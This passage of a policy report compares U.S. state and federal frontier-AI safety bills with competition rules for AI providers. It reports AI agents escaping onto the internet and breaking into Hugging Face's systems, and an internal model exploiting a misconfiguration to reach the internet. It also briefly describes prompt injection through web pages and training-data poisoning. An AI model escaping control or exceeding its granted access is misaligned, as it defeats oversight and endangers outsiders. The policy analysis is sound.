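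The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them. This assumes that models become dangerous only at ever larger scales. Distillation and heavy use of computation after training will probably make smaller models more dangerous too, and the Under Secretary would need a new law from Congress to cover them. In California, a state department advises the legislature each year on the state's definitions and can recommend changes in either direction.

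The bill also drops the injury condition, so developers must report any loss of control of a frontier model and any unauthorised access to its weights. The bill does not define loss of control, but agents roaming the internet without permission seem to qualify. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's live systems. If that alert gave the company reason to believe it had lost control of a model, a report would have been due by June 30. OpenAI might have replied that its on-call staff saw no reason to stop the test. Any frontier developer that fails to report can be fined up to a million dollars a day, whatever its revenue.

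### Outside verification and emergency orders

For a large developer, the bill's yearly audit resembles the one in Illinois. The auditor checks whether the company follows its plan, but under the bill the plan must also meet minimum requirements set by the Under Secretary. A very large developer must also hire an "independent verification organization", licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether the plan and safeguards are good enough. The bill expressly includes the risks of internal use in that judgment.

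The verifier can see unredacted records and interview staff. At least every six months, it sends a report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company can't ask for a softer version first. The company has 14 days to describe what it will do about any recommendations, and the verifier then has seven days to state whether the response is adequate. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

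The bill accepts safeguards if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is weak because the text does not specify whose benefits count, so a company could argue that its own expected profits offset a danger to other people. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, must refuse a licence that it thinks would endanger the public, however much cheap electricity the reactor would produce. The bill would also make verifiers immune from almost all lawsuits. Few firms might take the work without that protection, but it gives verifiers one less reason to be careful.

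The emergency power has no revenue test. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict any frontier developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and the Secretary can issue it without notice if the danger is too close to allow time for it. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on current facts. Unless the order provides otherwise, it extends to modified copies of the model and to later models trained substantially on the model's outputs. Violators face fines of up to 10 million dollars a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

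This is the clearest hazard trigger in any of these texts. It could apply to a company in the middle of a training run, even one that had never had a customer. But the finding would be hard to make, because the bill sets the same minimum for catastrophic risk as the state laws, 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage, and the Secretary would have to show that the danger was present or impending. There isn't enough public evidence to tell whether the July agents met that test.

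The same section would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The company could seek a hearing, where the Commerce Department would have to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court in Washington. Before that, a court could block a provisional order only on a constitutional claim.

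### Status in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act is still a bill. The House sent it to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists no later action. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first, but its sponsors could reintroduce it.

Democrats will control the next Congress. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) predicts some help for AI legislation from sceptical Republicans, but President Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry, and a bill would need his signature or a veto override. In September he and the heads of the largest AI companies agreed on voluntary measures such as internal and external audits. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope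 and timing of any new law as uncertain under a divided government.

### Five actors under four laws

The table shows how each law applies to the five actors from the opening section. It assumes that the chatbot company earns 2 billion dollars a year and has spent 12 billion on AI over three years, and that the in-house company earns 100 million a year and has spent 2 billion on AI over three years. It also assumes that the university is private, has a hospital, is in the state concerned, and has trained a frontier model on a modest AI budget.

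| Actor | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company selling a chatbot built on a frontier model | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties, with audits from 2028 | Top tier, with outside verification |
| Company using an unreleased frontier model in-house | Incident reports; no fines | Incident reports; no fines | Incident reports; no fines | Middle tier, with audits; emergency orders |
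| Government laboratory | Unclear; lawful federal activity excluded | Exempt | Exempt | Unclear; lawful federal activity excluded |
| University | Full duties | Exempt for academic research | Full duties | Lowest tier; emergency orders |
| Hobbyist modifying an open-weight model | Not covered | Not covered | Almost certainly not covered | Almost certainly not covered |
| Who enforces | State attorney general | State attorney general and Department of Financial Services | State attorney general and state emergency management agency | U.S. attorney general and state attorneys general who opt in |

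A company that sells a chatbot built on a modest model is outside all four laws, since its model falls below 10^26.

In California and New York, a frontier developer is someone who has personally used, or intends to use, enough computation to pass the threshold, which excludes a hobbyist tuning a downloaded model at home. The Illinois and federal definitions omit the wording about personal use, so a lawyer could argue that the hobbyist's total includes the original developer's training run. A court would probably reject this argument because it would turn thousands of amateurs into frontier developers. If a hobbyist stripped the safeguards from a dangerous model and posted it online, a regulator would have nothing to enforce against that person under any of the four laws.

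The maximum fines also differ: California's is $1 million per violation, while New York's rises to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois's also rose to $3 million in the engrossed text, an earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. For a company with $2 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine equals about four and a half hours of revenue.

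### Building models and using them

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released as a draft in June 2026. Under the draft, the federal government would oversee the development of AI models and override state laws on development for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). States would keep their power over how the models are used. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the override, warning that technology companies would use it in court to get state measures struck down, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

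The line between building and using AI differs from the line between safety and economics. Safety rules can cover building, such as a test of whether a new model can help design a virus, or use, such as a requirement that a doctor check an AI diagnosis. Economic rules can also cover either one. A limit on mergers between AI developers would apply to building, and a ban on landlords using shared software to fix rents would apply to use. Under the nuclear arrangement in *Pacific Gas & Electric*, the federal government regulated radiation safety and the states regulated need and cost, whereas under the draft both governments would regulate safety and both could regulate economic matters.

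The FRONTIER Act applies the same idea more narrowly. It would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. States could still regulate people who use or deploy AI, protect children and enforce general laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets. On November 19 Trahan issued a new summary under which stricter state laws would stand and the federal rules would be a minimum, but no revised bill text has followed.

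Internal deployment fits badly on either side of this line because the developer is building and using a model at once, as when OpenAI's engineers have a prototype write the code for its successor. The bill's definition of a developer includes one that builds a model for internal use, which points towards federal control. But its list of subjects that states must leave alone when they regulate use is "development, training, evaluation, or release", which omits internal use. If a state required companies to run hacking tests only on computers with no route to the internet, it could defend the rule as one about use, or as one that has nothing to do with disclosure, audits or reports. A company would call it a rule about evaluation. A line between safety and economic rules would avoid this argument, since the testing rule is plainly about safety, but it would bring back the disputes over motive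 that California's nuclear moratorium caused.

### For and against a revenue line

Supporters of a revenue threshold want to spare small firms. California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that it wished to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and a company with 20 employees would feel the cost of an audit far more than Google would. Revenue is also easy to establish. A company knows on January 1 whether it exceeded the threshold the previous year, and its accountants can prove it, whereas a spending test could lead to disputes over which salaries and chips count as AI. Companies also need money to hire staff who write the plans and answer the regulator's questions, so it may make sense to apply the duties only to companies that can afford to carry them out properly.

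The compute threshold already exempts most small developers. At an assumed rent of 2 dollars per chip per hour, the 100,000 chips that reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days would cost some 56 million dollars, before salaries and failed experiments. A developer that can pay that is not a small business in the usual sense. The revenue threshold further exempts only a few well-funded startups, nonprofits and laboratories with rich backers, some of which may be working on very capable models.

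The most important objection is that a model's danger does not depend on its developer's revenue. Unreleased and open-weight models may earn little or nothing, yet either can be dangerous. A company that stopped selling its strongest models because it thought them too dangerous, and relied on investors' money, would no longer be subject to the states' heavier duties after a year of low revenue. The duties can also apply late, because they depend on the previous year's revenue. A company that earned 400 million dollars in 2026 and 3 billion in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028. California's legislature acknowledged part of the problem in SB 53, writing that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that it may then need to pass another law.

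Some of these faults have simple remedies. The FRONTIER Act's rolling 36-month count, updated every month, shortens the lag, and its spending test better indicates what a developer might build. New York's discarded threshold of $100 million in training spending would have covered the laboratory with no sales. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, an advocacy group, supports mandatory audits for every frontier developer, according to AP.

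Revenue is a better basis for deciding how much paperwork a developer must file than for deciding whether it must act safely. Aviation law already treats airlines and private pilots this way. The FRONTIER Act is closer to this approach than the state laws are, because its incident reports, fines and emergency orders apply regardless of revenue. But it still lets a developer with a lot of computing power and few customers skip the audit, which is the duty most likely to reveal a problem before an incident occurs.

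## Economic rules for commercial model providers

A developer's revenue is a much better guide to its power over customers and rivals than to the danger its models pose. In a system that regulates safety and markets separately, the economic rules would address that power. Some of these rules already exist in general competition law and in the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), which restricts how the largest online platforms treat the businesses and people who depend on them. Others are proposals borrowed from railway and telephone law.

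### Where the market power is

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, describe the industry as four layers. Applications such as ChatGPT rely on models, the models run in cloud companies' data centres, and the data centres use specialised chips. A company with power in a lower layer can use it in the layers above, for example by giving its own model cheaper computing than it gives a rival's.

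Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) calculates that the index for paid access to language models fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. OpenAI's share dropped from 65 to 34 percent, while the Chinese company DeepSeek rose from zero to 13 percent in 18 months. The paper calls the market "moderately concentrated", which fits American merger authorities' 2010 guidelines. Under their 2023 guidelines, any market above 1,800 is highly concentrated, including this one. The top four firms still hold 81 percent of the market.

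The neighbouring layers look more settled. Amazon has 30 percent of the European cloud market and Microsoft 25 percent, according to TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*. On phones, nearly everyone in Europe uses Apple's operating system or Google's Android. Fiona Scott Morton, an economist at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, regards this as the bottleneck for AI assistants. She points out in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026) that most people carry one phone, so an assistant that works badly on it has little chance of reaching them.

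### Mergers, partnerships and dominance

Merger law tries to stop companies from buying the competitors that keep their prices down. A merger raises the market's concentration index by twice the product of the two firms' market shares, so combining two model providers with 8 percent each would raise it by 2 × 8 × 8 = 128 points. Under the 2023 American guidelines, a merger is presumed illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 points in a highly concentrated market, so even a deal between two mid-sized providers could face a challenge.

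Cloud companies have mostly invested in model developers instead of buying them. Amazon has invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which named Amazon's cloud its primary training partner. Such a deal can tie a developer to one cloud without giving the investor the control that merger law usually requires for a review. In March 2025 Britain's competition authority decided it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft's influence had not grown into control. Scott Morton thinks Apple and Google's partnership on Gemini models, announced in January 2026, may also need an investigation, depending on how well Apple opens its phones to other assistants.

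Competition law also restrains companies that are already dominant. In June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to let rival AI assistants back onto WhatsApp while it investigates whether shutting them out was illegal, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *What's Happening In Digital Markets Competition Regulation?* (2026). Under guidelines the Commission issued in September, a company with less than 40 percent of a market is unlikely to be dominant. OpenAI's 34 percent would fall below that threshold, but the Commission can still find dominance where customers are locked in or the company controls a family of connected products.

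A university that trains a model for its own research has no market share to measure, and if two universities combined their AI laboratories, no customer would lose a choice of supplier. A company that keeps its best model in-house is a harder case, because its rivals might badly want access. Under the September guidelines, a dominant firm may be abusing its position if it restricts access to something it built for outsiders to use, even if rivals could manage without it. If the developer never offered the model to anyone, an older and stricter test probably still applies, and rivals would have to show that they can't do without it. So economic law also has a rule that depends on whether a product is supplied to others. The rule makes sense here, since forcing every company to share its internal tools would discourage companies from building them.

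### Assistants under the Digital Markets Act

The DMA sets rules in advance because competition cases take so long. European and American authorities spent more than a decade on Google's conduct in search, with little success in Scott Morton's view. The Act applies to companies that the European Commission designates as "gatekeepers" for particular services. In April 2026 there were seven gatekeepers and 23 such services, including Google Search, Android and WhatsApp, but no AI chatbot. Many respondents to a public consultation wanted the Act to cover AI more fully. The Commission answered in its *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) that the Act did not need amending, and that it would consider designating some AI services as "virtual assistants", a category already in the text.

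In July 2026 the Commission used the Act to order Google to give rival assistants the same access to Android that Gemini has. The order covers 11 features, including information stored across apps and tools that let an assistant operate other apps (Bologa, *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI Without Closing the Door*, 2026). A second order requires Google to share search data, including with AI services that search the web. Google has appealed against both orders, according to Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026).

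These duties fall on Google because it controls Android and a search engine, regardless of how good its Gemini model is. OpenAI and Anthropic benefit from them, and a hobbyist's assistant could too. Universities are not at risk of becoming gatekeepers, because gatekeeper status under the Act depends on an entrenched position between businesses and their customers.

Cloud services may be regulated next. In *Commission reaches preliminary position* (2026), a June press release, the European Commission proposed to make Amazon and Microsoft gatekeepers for their cloud services, citing high switching costs and the companies' long-standing market leads. It also found that their AI tools and partnerships had become decisive in customers' choice of cloud. Amazon replies that the market is competitive and that another EU law already requires clouds to work together. TechRadar reports that Reuters'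 sources expect a decision within weeks.

### Rules borrowed from railways and telephones

Narechania and Sitaraman want to go further and apply the law of networks and utilities. Their most drastic tool is structural separation, which bars a company from certain lines of business. In 1906 Congress stopped railways from carrying most goods they had a stake in, so that a railway could not favour its own coal over another mine's. The equivalent for AI would stop cloud companies from also selling models and applications, so Google, Microsoft and Amazon would have to choose between these businesses or break themselves up.

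A milder rule would let them keep both businesses but require them to serve all customers on equal terms and at published prices. Regulators could apply it to chips, clouds, commercial datasets or the models themselves. The rule has to cover prices because a cloud company could otherwise accept a rival as a customer but charge it a ruinous rate. Narechania and Sitaraman acknowledge that this rule is harder to enforce than separation. Anyone can see whether a cloud company owns a model business, but to check for equal terms a regulator has to examine individual deals or wait for complaints from customers who may be afraid to annoy their supplier.

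They also suggest a public option, meaning a government cloud that would compete with private ones and offer researchers affordable computing. A public option adds a supplier without imposing rules on any company, so it carries less risk if the diagnosis of market power is wrong.

Of these rules, setting the price of model access directly would be the hardest to justify. The price of a given level of model ability has been falling so fast that any official price would soon be too high, and regulators might be slow to update it. The old airline board could take years to decide on a single route. Cloud computing is a better candidate for utility rules because the same few companies have led it for years. None of these rules would serve a purpose for a university that runs its own computers, because it has no customers to overcharge or treat unequally.

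### Customers and rights-holders

Customers can be vulnerable even when there are several suppliers. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that someone who has used a chatbot for two years cannot easily move their history to another provider. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) notes a similar problem for business customers: each provider has its own format for connecting a model to outside tools, so switching can get harder even while prices fall. The natural remedies are a right to take one's data elsewhere and a common technical interface. Telephone customers found it easier to leave a bad company once regulators required companies to let them keep their numbers. Neither remedy applies to a laboratory that only runs its own experiments, because it has no users.

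Publishers face a different imbalance of bargaining power with Google, which is replacing its list of links with AI-written results. These give people less reason to visit the sites the results draw on, but a newspaper that objects can hardly withdraw from Google Search altogether. The Commission has opened an antitrust investigation into Google's use of online content for AI. France's competition authority has ordered Meta to resume talks with publishers over payment for news, after finding that Meta had likely abused a dominant position by dictating terms.

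Copyright is not a purely economic rule, because copying a book without permission can infringe the author's rights even if nobody sells the result. The EU's 2019 copyright directive still gives non-commercial research organisations, such as universities, a wider exception than other developers, though it doesn't exempt them from copyright. They may copy works to which they have lawful access in order to analyse them for scientific research, even if the owner objects. Everyone else must respect a publisher's decision to opt out.

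### When a free model is a commercial one

Economic law needs a test for free products because many companies give away one thing to sell another. The EU's Court of Justice applies competition law to any body that offers goods or services on a market, whatever its legal form and however it is funded. In a 2016 case about free Wi-Fi at a German lighting and sound equipment shop, the court held that free Wi-Fi is a service provided for payment if a business offers it to advertise its goods, because the price of the goods then includes the cost of the Wi-Fi. For AI, a workable version of the test would be whether the supplier expects to recover the cost of the free model from something else it sells.

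A free chatbot funded by advertising or by a company's other products clearly passes this test. Google's search monopoly was an antitrust problem even though users don't pay to search. The same chatbot run by a charity on donations would fail the test, and there would be little reason to apply economic rules to it.

Some EU rules apply whether or not a provider is commercial. Under the Digital Services Act, which covers online content, any platform or search engine with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU has extra duties. The Commission added ChatGPT to the list as a search engine in August 2026, after OpenAI reported more than 159 million EU users, according to AFP's *ChatGPT Becomes First AI Chatbot To Face Tougher EU Rules* (2026). Wikipedia, which is non-profit and carries no advertising, is on the same list. The duties concern illegal content, children and elections, so it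 makes sense to count users instead of sales. User numbers would be a poor trigger for price or access rules, because they would bring in a charity that has nothing to overcharge for.

A non-profit is a commercial provider to the extent that it sells access to a model. It can impose bad terms on its customers, overcharge them, or use the income to push out a rival, just as a company can. In the United States, however, the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices generally doesn't reach genuine non-profits, though the Justice Department can still bring antitrust cases against them. If a university sold model access to local firms, economic rules should cover that service but not the research models it doesn't sell.

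Open-weight releases are the hardest to classify. A cloud company might publish a model's weights for free, hoping that businesses will pay to run the model on its servers. The release is commercial by the Wi-Fi test and counts as placing on the market under the AI Act. But economic rules would have little to regulate in the model itself, because once the weights are public, other companies can host the model and undercut the developer. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found more than 20 hosts competing to serve some open models.

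If a developer gives away a model's weights to attract customers to its cloud business, any market power would come from the cloud. Narechania and Sitaraman compare such releases to Android, which Google made open source and which became one of only two real choices in its market. A regulator worried about this strategy should therefore look at the cloud business, for instance at whether the free model runs properly only on the developer's own servers or has a licence that bars rivals from using it. A volunteer group that publishes the same weights but has no cloud business would fall outside economic law, although a safety rule might still apply to it.

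### The case that competition already works

Many economists would say that a market like this needs nothing beyond ordinary antitrust law. The best evidence for this view comes from Demirer and colleagues, who used records from Microsoft's cloud and from OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to hundreds of models. Between January and December 2025, the number of available models rose from 253 to 651, and the number of companies making them from 43 to 85. The price of matching the ability of the best 2023 models fell about a thousandfold. A leading model typically kept first place for only a few months, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share of OpenRouter at some point in the year.

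Potential rivals can also put pressure on a company before any customer leaves. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* reports that DeepSeek has been the reference point for Chinese prices since early 2025, even for customers who never switched to it. A cheap alternative strengthens even a loyal customer's bargaining position. Some customers do switch, such as the startup Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek.

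Other findings are less reassuring. Open models cost about 90 percent less than closed ones of similar ability, yet they never had more than 30 percent of OpenRouter's traffic. Either the benchmarks don't measure something customers value, or switching is harder than it looks. More than half of firms used a single model in any given month, and most of the others sent over 90 percent of their work to one. Nearly all the new developers made open models, while the number of closed-model developers stayed about the same, probably because a leading model is expensive to train. OpenRouter exists to make switching easy, so its data probably overstate how readily other customers would switch. Three of the paper's four authors had ties to Amazon or Microsoft, though those ties don't explain the figures.

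Scott Morton accepts that competition among assistants is strong today, but worries that it could end quickly. Google can learn from the people who use Gemini on their phones, and rivals who can't reach those people learn less. Google also had several competitors in search when it began paying to be the default.

The evidence for special rules is stronger for clouds and phone operating systems than for model sales. A company such as Anthropic, which sells models but owns no phone operating system and rents much of its computing, has rivals that customers can turn to, and general competition law seems enough for it for now. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple would face most of the new duties, mainly for businesses they had before ChatGPT existed.

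### Where safety and competition collide

Safety duties can further concentrate an already concentrated market. Suppose that testing, auditing and securing a new model costs 50 million dollars. Providers bill by the token, a fragment of a word. A developer that sells 100 trillion tokens, slightly fewer than OpenRouter handled in all of 2025, needs 50 cents per million tokens to recover the cost. A developer that sells ten times as many needs only 5 cents. In mid-2025 closed models cost an average of 1.86 dollars per million tokens and open ones 23 cents, so the smaller developer could recover the cost only by charging closed-model prices. Narechania and Sitaraman concede that one safety measure they discuss, licensing the users of clouds and models, might raise barriers to new firms.

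Economic rules mostly avoid this problem because they can exempt small firms without becoming less effective. The Commission notes that the DMA imposes no compliance costs on companies that aren't gatekeepers, and small firms aren't gatekeepers. A safety law that exempts small developers, as the American revenue thresholds do, may exempt a dangerous one. It would be better to keep the duty and reduce its cost, for instance by having a public body test small developers' models for free.

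Competition can also hurt safety. The companies that host open models compete mainly on price and speed, and most of them did not train or test the models they serve. Developers that pay for testing have to compete with them. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* estimates that when training costs are 10 percent higher, prices are only about 4 percent higher, so developers can't simply pass on large fixed costs such as safety testing. The pressure is less severe than the thousandfold fall in prices suggests, because customers keep moving to better models and the average price they pay per token has stayed roughly constant. Developers rarely publish their safety budgets, so outsiders can't easily tell whether competition has cut them. Congress had the same worry about airlines in 1978 and ordered yearly reports on it. Similar reports on AI developers would be an inexpensive precaution.

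Developers might try to relieve competitive pressure by agreeing not to rush or undercut each other, but antitrust law makes that risky. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence and told the engineers to take the argument to Congress. A safety law that binds every developer avoids this problem, since nobody can win customers by skipping the tests.

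Equal-access rules conflict with safety more directly. A strict duty to serve all customers alike would have prevented Anthropic from limiting Mythos Preview to selected organisations that were fixing their software. A lawmaker could allow refusals on safety grounds, but dominant companies would have an incentive to justify any refusal that way.

Europe is already having this argument over Android, where Google must open 11 features to other apps. Any app may use six of them, including live access to the microphone, camera and screen, after the Commission rejected Google's request to restrict them. For the other five, Google can require an assistant to first get a certificate from Google or an approved independent body. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) argues that certification gives Google back some of the discretion the Commission had meant to remove. Bologa worries more about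 the six open features, because users can't judge whether an unknown assistant will keep their conversations secure, and wants independent experts to test the safeguards. Independent testing seems right, because Google knows best whether the danger is real but has a commercial motive to exaggerate it.

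## The argument for separate regimes, premise by premise

The argument for giving safety rules and economic rules different scopes has four premises:

1. The danger that a general-purpose model poses to outsiders does not depend on anyone selling it.
2. The economic harm it does mostly depends on commerce.
3. A single trigger for both kinds of rule will therefore miss people it should cover or cover people it should leave alone.
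4. Regulators can tell the two kinds of rule apart in practice.

Anyone who accepts all four premises should want two sets of rules, each with its own trigger. The argument doesn't settle how strict either set should be or how many agencies should enforce the rules. Someone who thinks the danger from AI is small could accept every premise and still want a very short safety law.

### Does danger depend on a sale?

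The Hugging Face break-in showed that a model nobody can buy can harm outsiders. A better objection is that such models may account for only a small part of the total danger. Release gives millions of people, some of them criminals, access to a model, and businesses come to depend on it. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe attacks on a widely used system that would do great damage even if the model had no dangerous abilities of its own. An attacker could hide instructions in a web page that AI agents read, or slip examples into the training data that make the model malfunction on a signal, and systems across the economy could fail together. A model that stays in the laboratory can't cause a failure of that kind. If most of the danger comes with release, a law that starts at release covers most of it.

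That is a good reason to put extra duties on sellers, as aviation law does with airlines, but it only weakly supports exempting everyone else. Some risks are highest before release, when developers test models with the safeguards off and give them access to source code and training systems.

Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, considers the odds of an AI catastrophe fairly low and is wary of new rules. One proposal Lorica reviews would make a laboratory offer a model to the public for three to nine months before using it for internal research. Lorica is unconvinced because public use may not reveal what a model would do with access to a laboratory's research tools. In September 2026, an internal OpenAI model exploited a network misconfiguration to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards. The premise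 is true if it means that danger can begin before any sale, but it would be false if it meant that selling adds no danger.

### Does economic harm depend on commerce?

A company can do economic damage with a model it never sells. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that uses a powerful model in-house to make money on the financial markets. A developer could also keep its best model and undercut its customers by writing software more cheaply than they can with the older model it sells them. Rules that applied only to suppliers of models would miss both cases.

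But the developer is still trading in something. Securities regulators can act against a manipulative trade whatever tool produced it, and competition law covers a software company however it writes its code. Commercial activity in the market where the harm occurs should therefore trigger economic rules, even if the developer doesn't supply a model. For example, if two universities agreed to hold down the pay of their AI researchers, American antitrust law could apply, because hiring is commerce even when the research is not for sale.

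Job losses fit the premise less well, which is why the premise includes the word "mostly". A firm can harm its staff by replacing them with a model it never sells, and the law that could help them applies to employers whether or not they sell AI. It is hard to think of an economic harm that a regulator should correct when a laboratory only studies its model or volunteers give one away. Volunteers might bankrupt a company that sells a similar model, but competition law doesn't normally protect a business from a free alternative unless the giver plans to recover the cost later.

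### Can one trigger serve both?

Let H be the set of people whose activity could seriously endanger the public, and S the set of people who sell AI. Safety rules should cover H and economic rules should cover S. If a single trigger applies both kinds of rule to the same set, T, then both cover the right people only if H and S are identical. The table shows who is wrongly covered or missed under the four obvious choices of T, where "non-sellers" means in-house developers, government laboratories and hobbyists who modify powerful models.

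| Single trigger | Mistakes in safety rules | Mistakes in economic rules |
|---|---|---|
| Sells AI (S) | Misses dangerous non-sellers; burdens the seller of a modest chatbot | None |
| Could endanger the public (H) | None | Misses the seller of a modest chatbot; burdens non-sellers |
| Both (S and H) | Misses dangerous non-sellers | Misses the seller of a modest chatbot |
| Either (S or H) | Burdens the seller of a modest chatbot | Burdens non-sellers |

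One bill in Congress would use a single compute threshold to address both safety and competition. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want the Department of Energy to evaluate every model trained with more than 10^26 operations for loss of control, threats to infrastructure and serious erosion of competition. A company that dominated a market with a smaller model would avoid the competition review, even though it should face one.

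The obvious reply is that H and S are nearly the same. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, counts roughly five frontier laboratories. The leading American ones all sell their models. A law that covered every model inside any company that sells one would cover most of the danger today without a separate trigger.

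This is largely right as a description of 2026, and it would be a sensible stopgap. But adopting it already means accepting that safety duties should extend to models that aren't for sale. It also works only while developers of dangerous models keep selling, and it leaves out government laboratories entirely. The number of such developers may also grow. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article, recounts how California legislators drafting the vetoed 2024 bill dropped a clause that covered models likely to perform as well as those above its compute threshold. Governor Newsom then objected in his veto message that the bill would miss smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous.

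### The burden on research and open-weight projects

A hazard trigger applies even to developers who have no customers to pay for their compliance. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an early essay against licensing AI development, argued for regulating applications and leaving open-source developers free. Its concern applies especially to volunteer projects. A company can name an officer to sign a safety plan and let an inspector into its offices, but a project with forty contributors in a dozen countries may have no officers or offices. Some duties make no sense for such a project. Khan points out that a developer can't observe incidents once the weights are public, so a duty to report them would in effect exempt open models.

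A high threshold addresses most of this, because nearly all academic and volunteer work falls far below it. For the few projects above the threshold, the most important duty is a test before publication, which a public laboratory could run for free. Testing would delay some releases and occasionally prevent one, which people who value open research will reasonably count as a loss.

The answer doesn't work for a hobbyist who strips the safeguards from a published model. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a future where models well behind the frontier could help someone make a biological weapon, and they admit that they "do not have any very good answer." Strict limits on possessing models would threaten personal liberty and might fail unless other countries adopted them too. They would rather spend heavily on making infrastructure harder to attack. That seems right, and it means that a hazard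 trigger would also leave part of H uncovered, though less than a market trigger does.

### Seeing inside private laboratories

A market regulator can try a product by opening an account, but a safety regulator has to find out what a company is doing internally. A hazard trigger may work no better than a market trigger if companies decide in private whether the rule applies to them. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* cites Meta, which repeatedly assured regulators about privacy while failing to protect its users' data. Even full access may not be enough. Nat Purser, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, told AP that it is getting harder to understand why the models do what they do.

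A trigger based on dangerous abilities makes the problem worse. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that if discovering a dangerous ability brought a developer under the law, developers would have a reason not to look for one.

The best remedy is to choose a trigger that outsiders can check, such as spending or computing capacity, and then send people into the companies. According to Lorica, Anthropic has already given researchers from METR, a model evaluator, access similar to an employee's. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal published in November, would station federal examiners inside the leading companies while they build their models, as bank and nuclear regulators do.

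It matters who pays the inspectors. Lorica notes that banks paid the rating agencies that gave top grades to bad mortgage securities before the financial crisis, and prefers the example of Underwriters Laboratories, which has long tested how products fail. Khan adds that private assessors are most useful when a government has too many assessments to do itself. A government with five companies to assess could do the work with its own staff.

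Government laboratories remain a problem because they can keep both their spending and their models secret. A regulator could oversee them only if legislators gave it clearance, as Congress did when it put military anthrax under the select-agent rules.

### Can regulators tell the rules apart?

Many duties serve both aims. A safety regulator can use an incident report to learn about a dangerous model, and customers can use it to learn whether a supplier lost their data. Independent tests could help a company choose between models and help an insurer set a premium, as Lorica notes. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) asks governments to create channels through which developers can report distillation attacks on their models. Such reports would help the government find powerful copies that lack safeguards, and would also help Anthropic stop a cheaper competitor.

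Khan expects this overlap to lead to years of litigation. OpenAI wants a federal law to override state laws on "the same frontier safety risks," and Khan predicts disputes over where those risks end and ordinary consumer protection begins. Even the word "incident" is hard to define. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and four years later there is still no settled definition of what companies must report.

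Instead of classifying every duty by its aim, regulators can ask whether it would still make sense if the developer had no customers. A duty to report that an agent has escaped onto the internet would, so it belongs under the hazard trigger, while a duty to publish prices would not. For distillation, reporting to the government passes the test, but sharing reports among rivals deserves a competition authority's attention.

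An incident report filed with a safety agency can still serve customers, because the agency can forward the relevant parts. After the July break-in, for example, a safety regulator would have wanted to know how the agents got out, while Modal's customer needed to know what they had done to its application. Companies could reasonably object to filing the same facts twice, and a single form sent to two recipients would solve that.

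Regulators can use the test to tell most safety rules from market rules, but some of the most important decisions in the industry will need both kinds of judgment. The November framework would confine its examiners to national security and keep them out of "business decisions", but a release date is both a business decision and a safety decision. When OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August, an examiner could hardly have judged Astra's safeguards without an opinion on the release schedule. Rules on who may have access to a model raise the same difficulty.

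### Stretching market law to cover internal use

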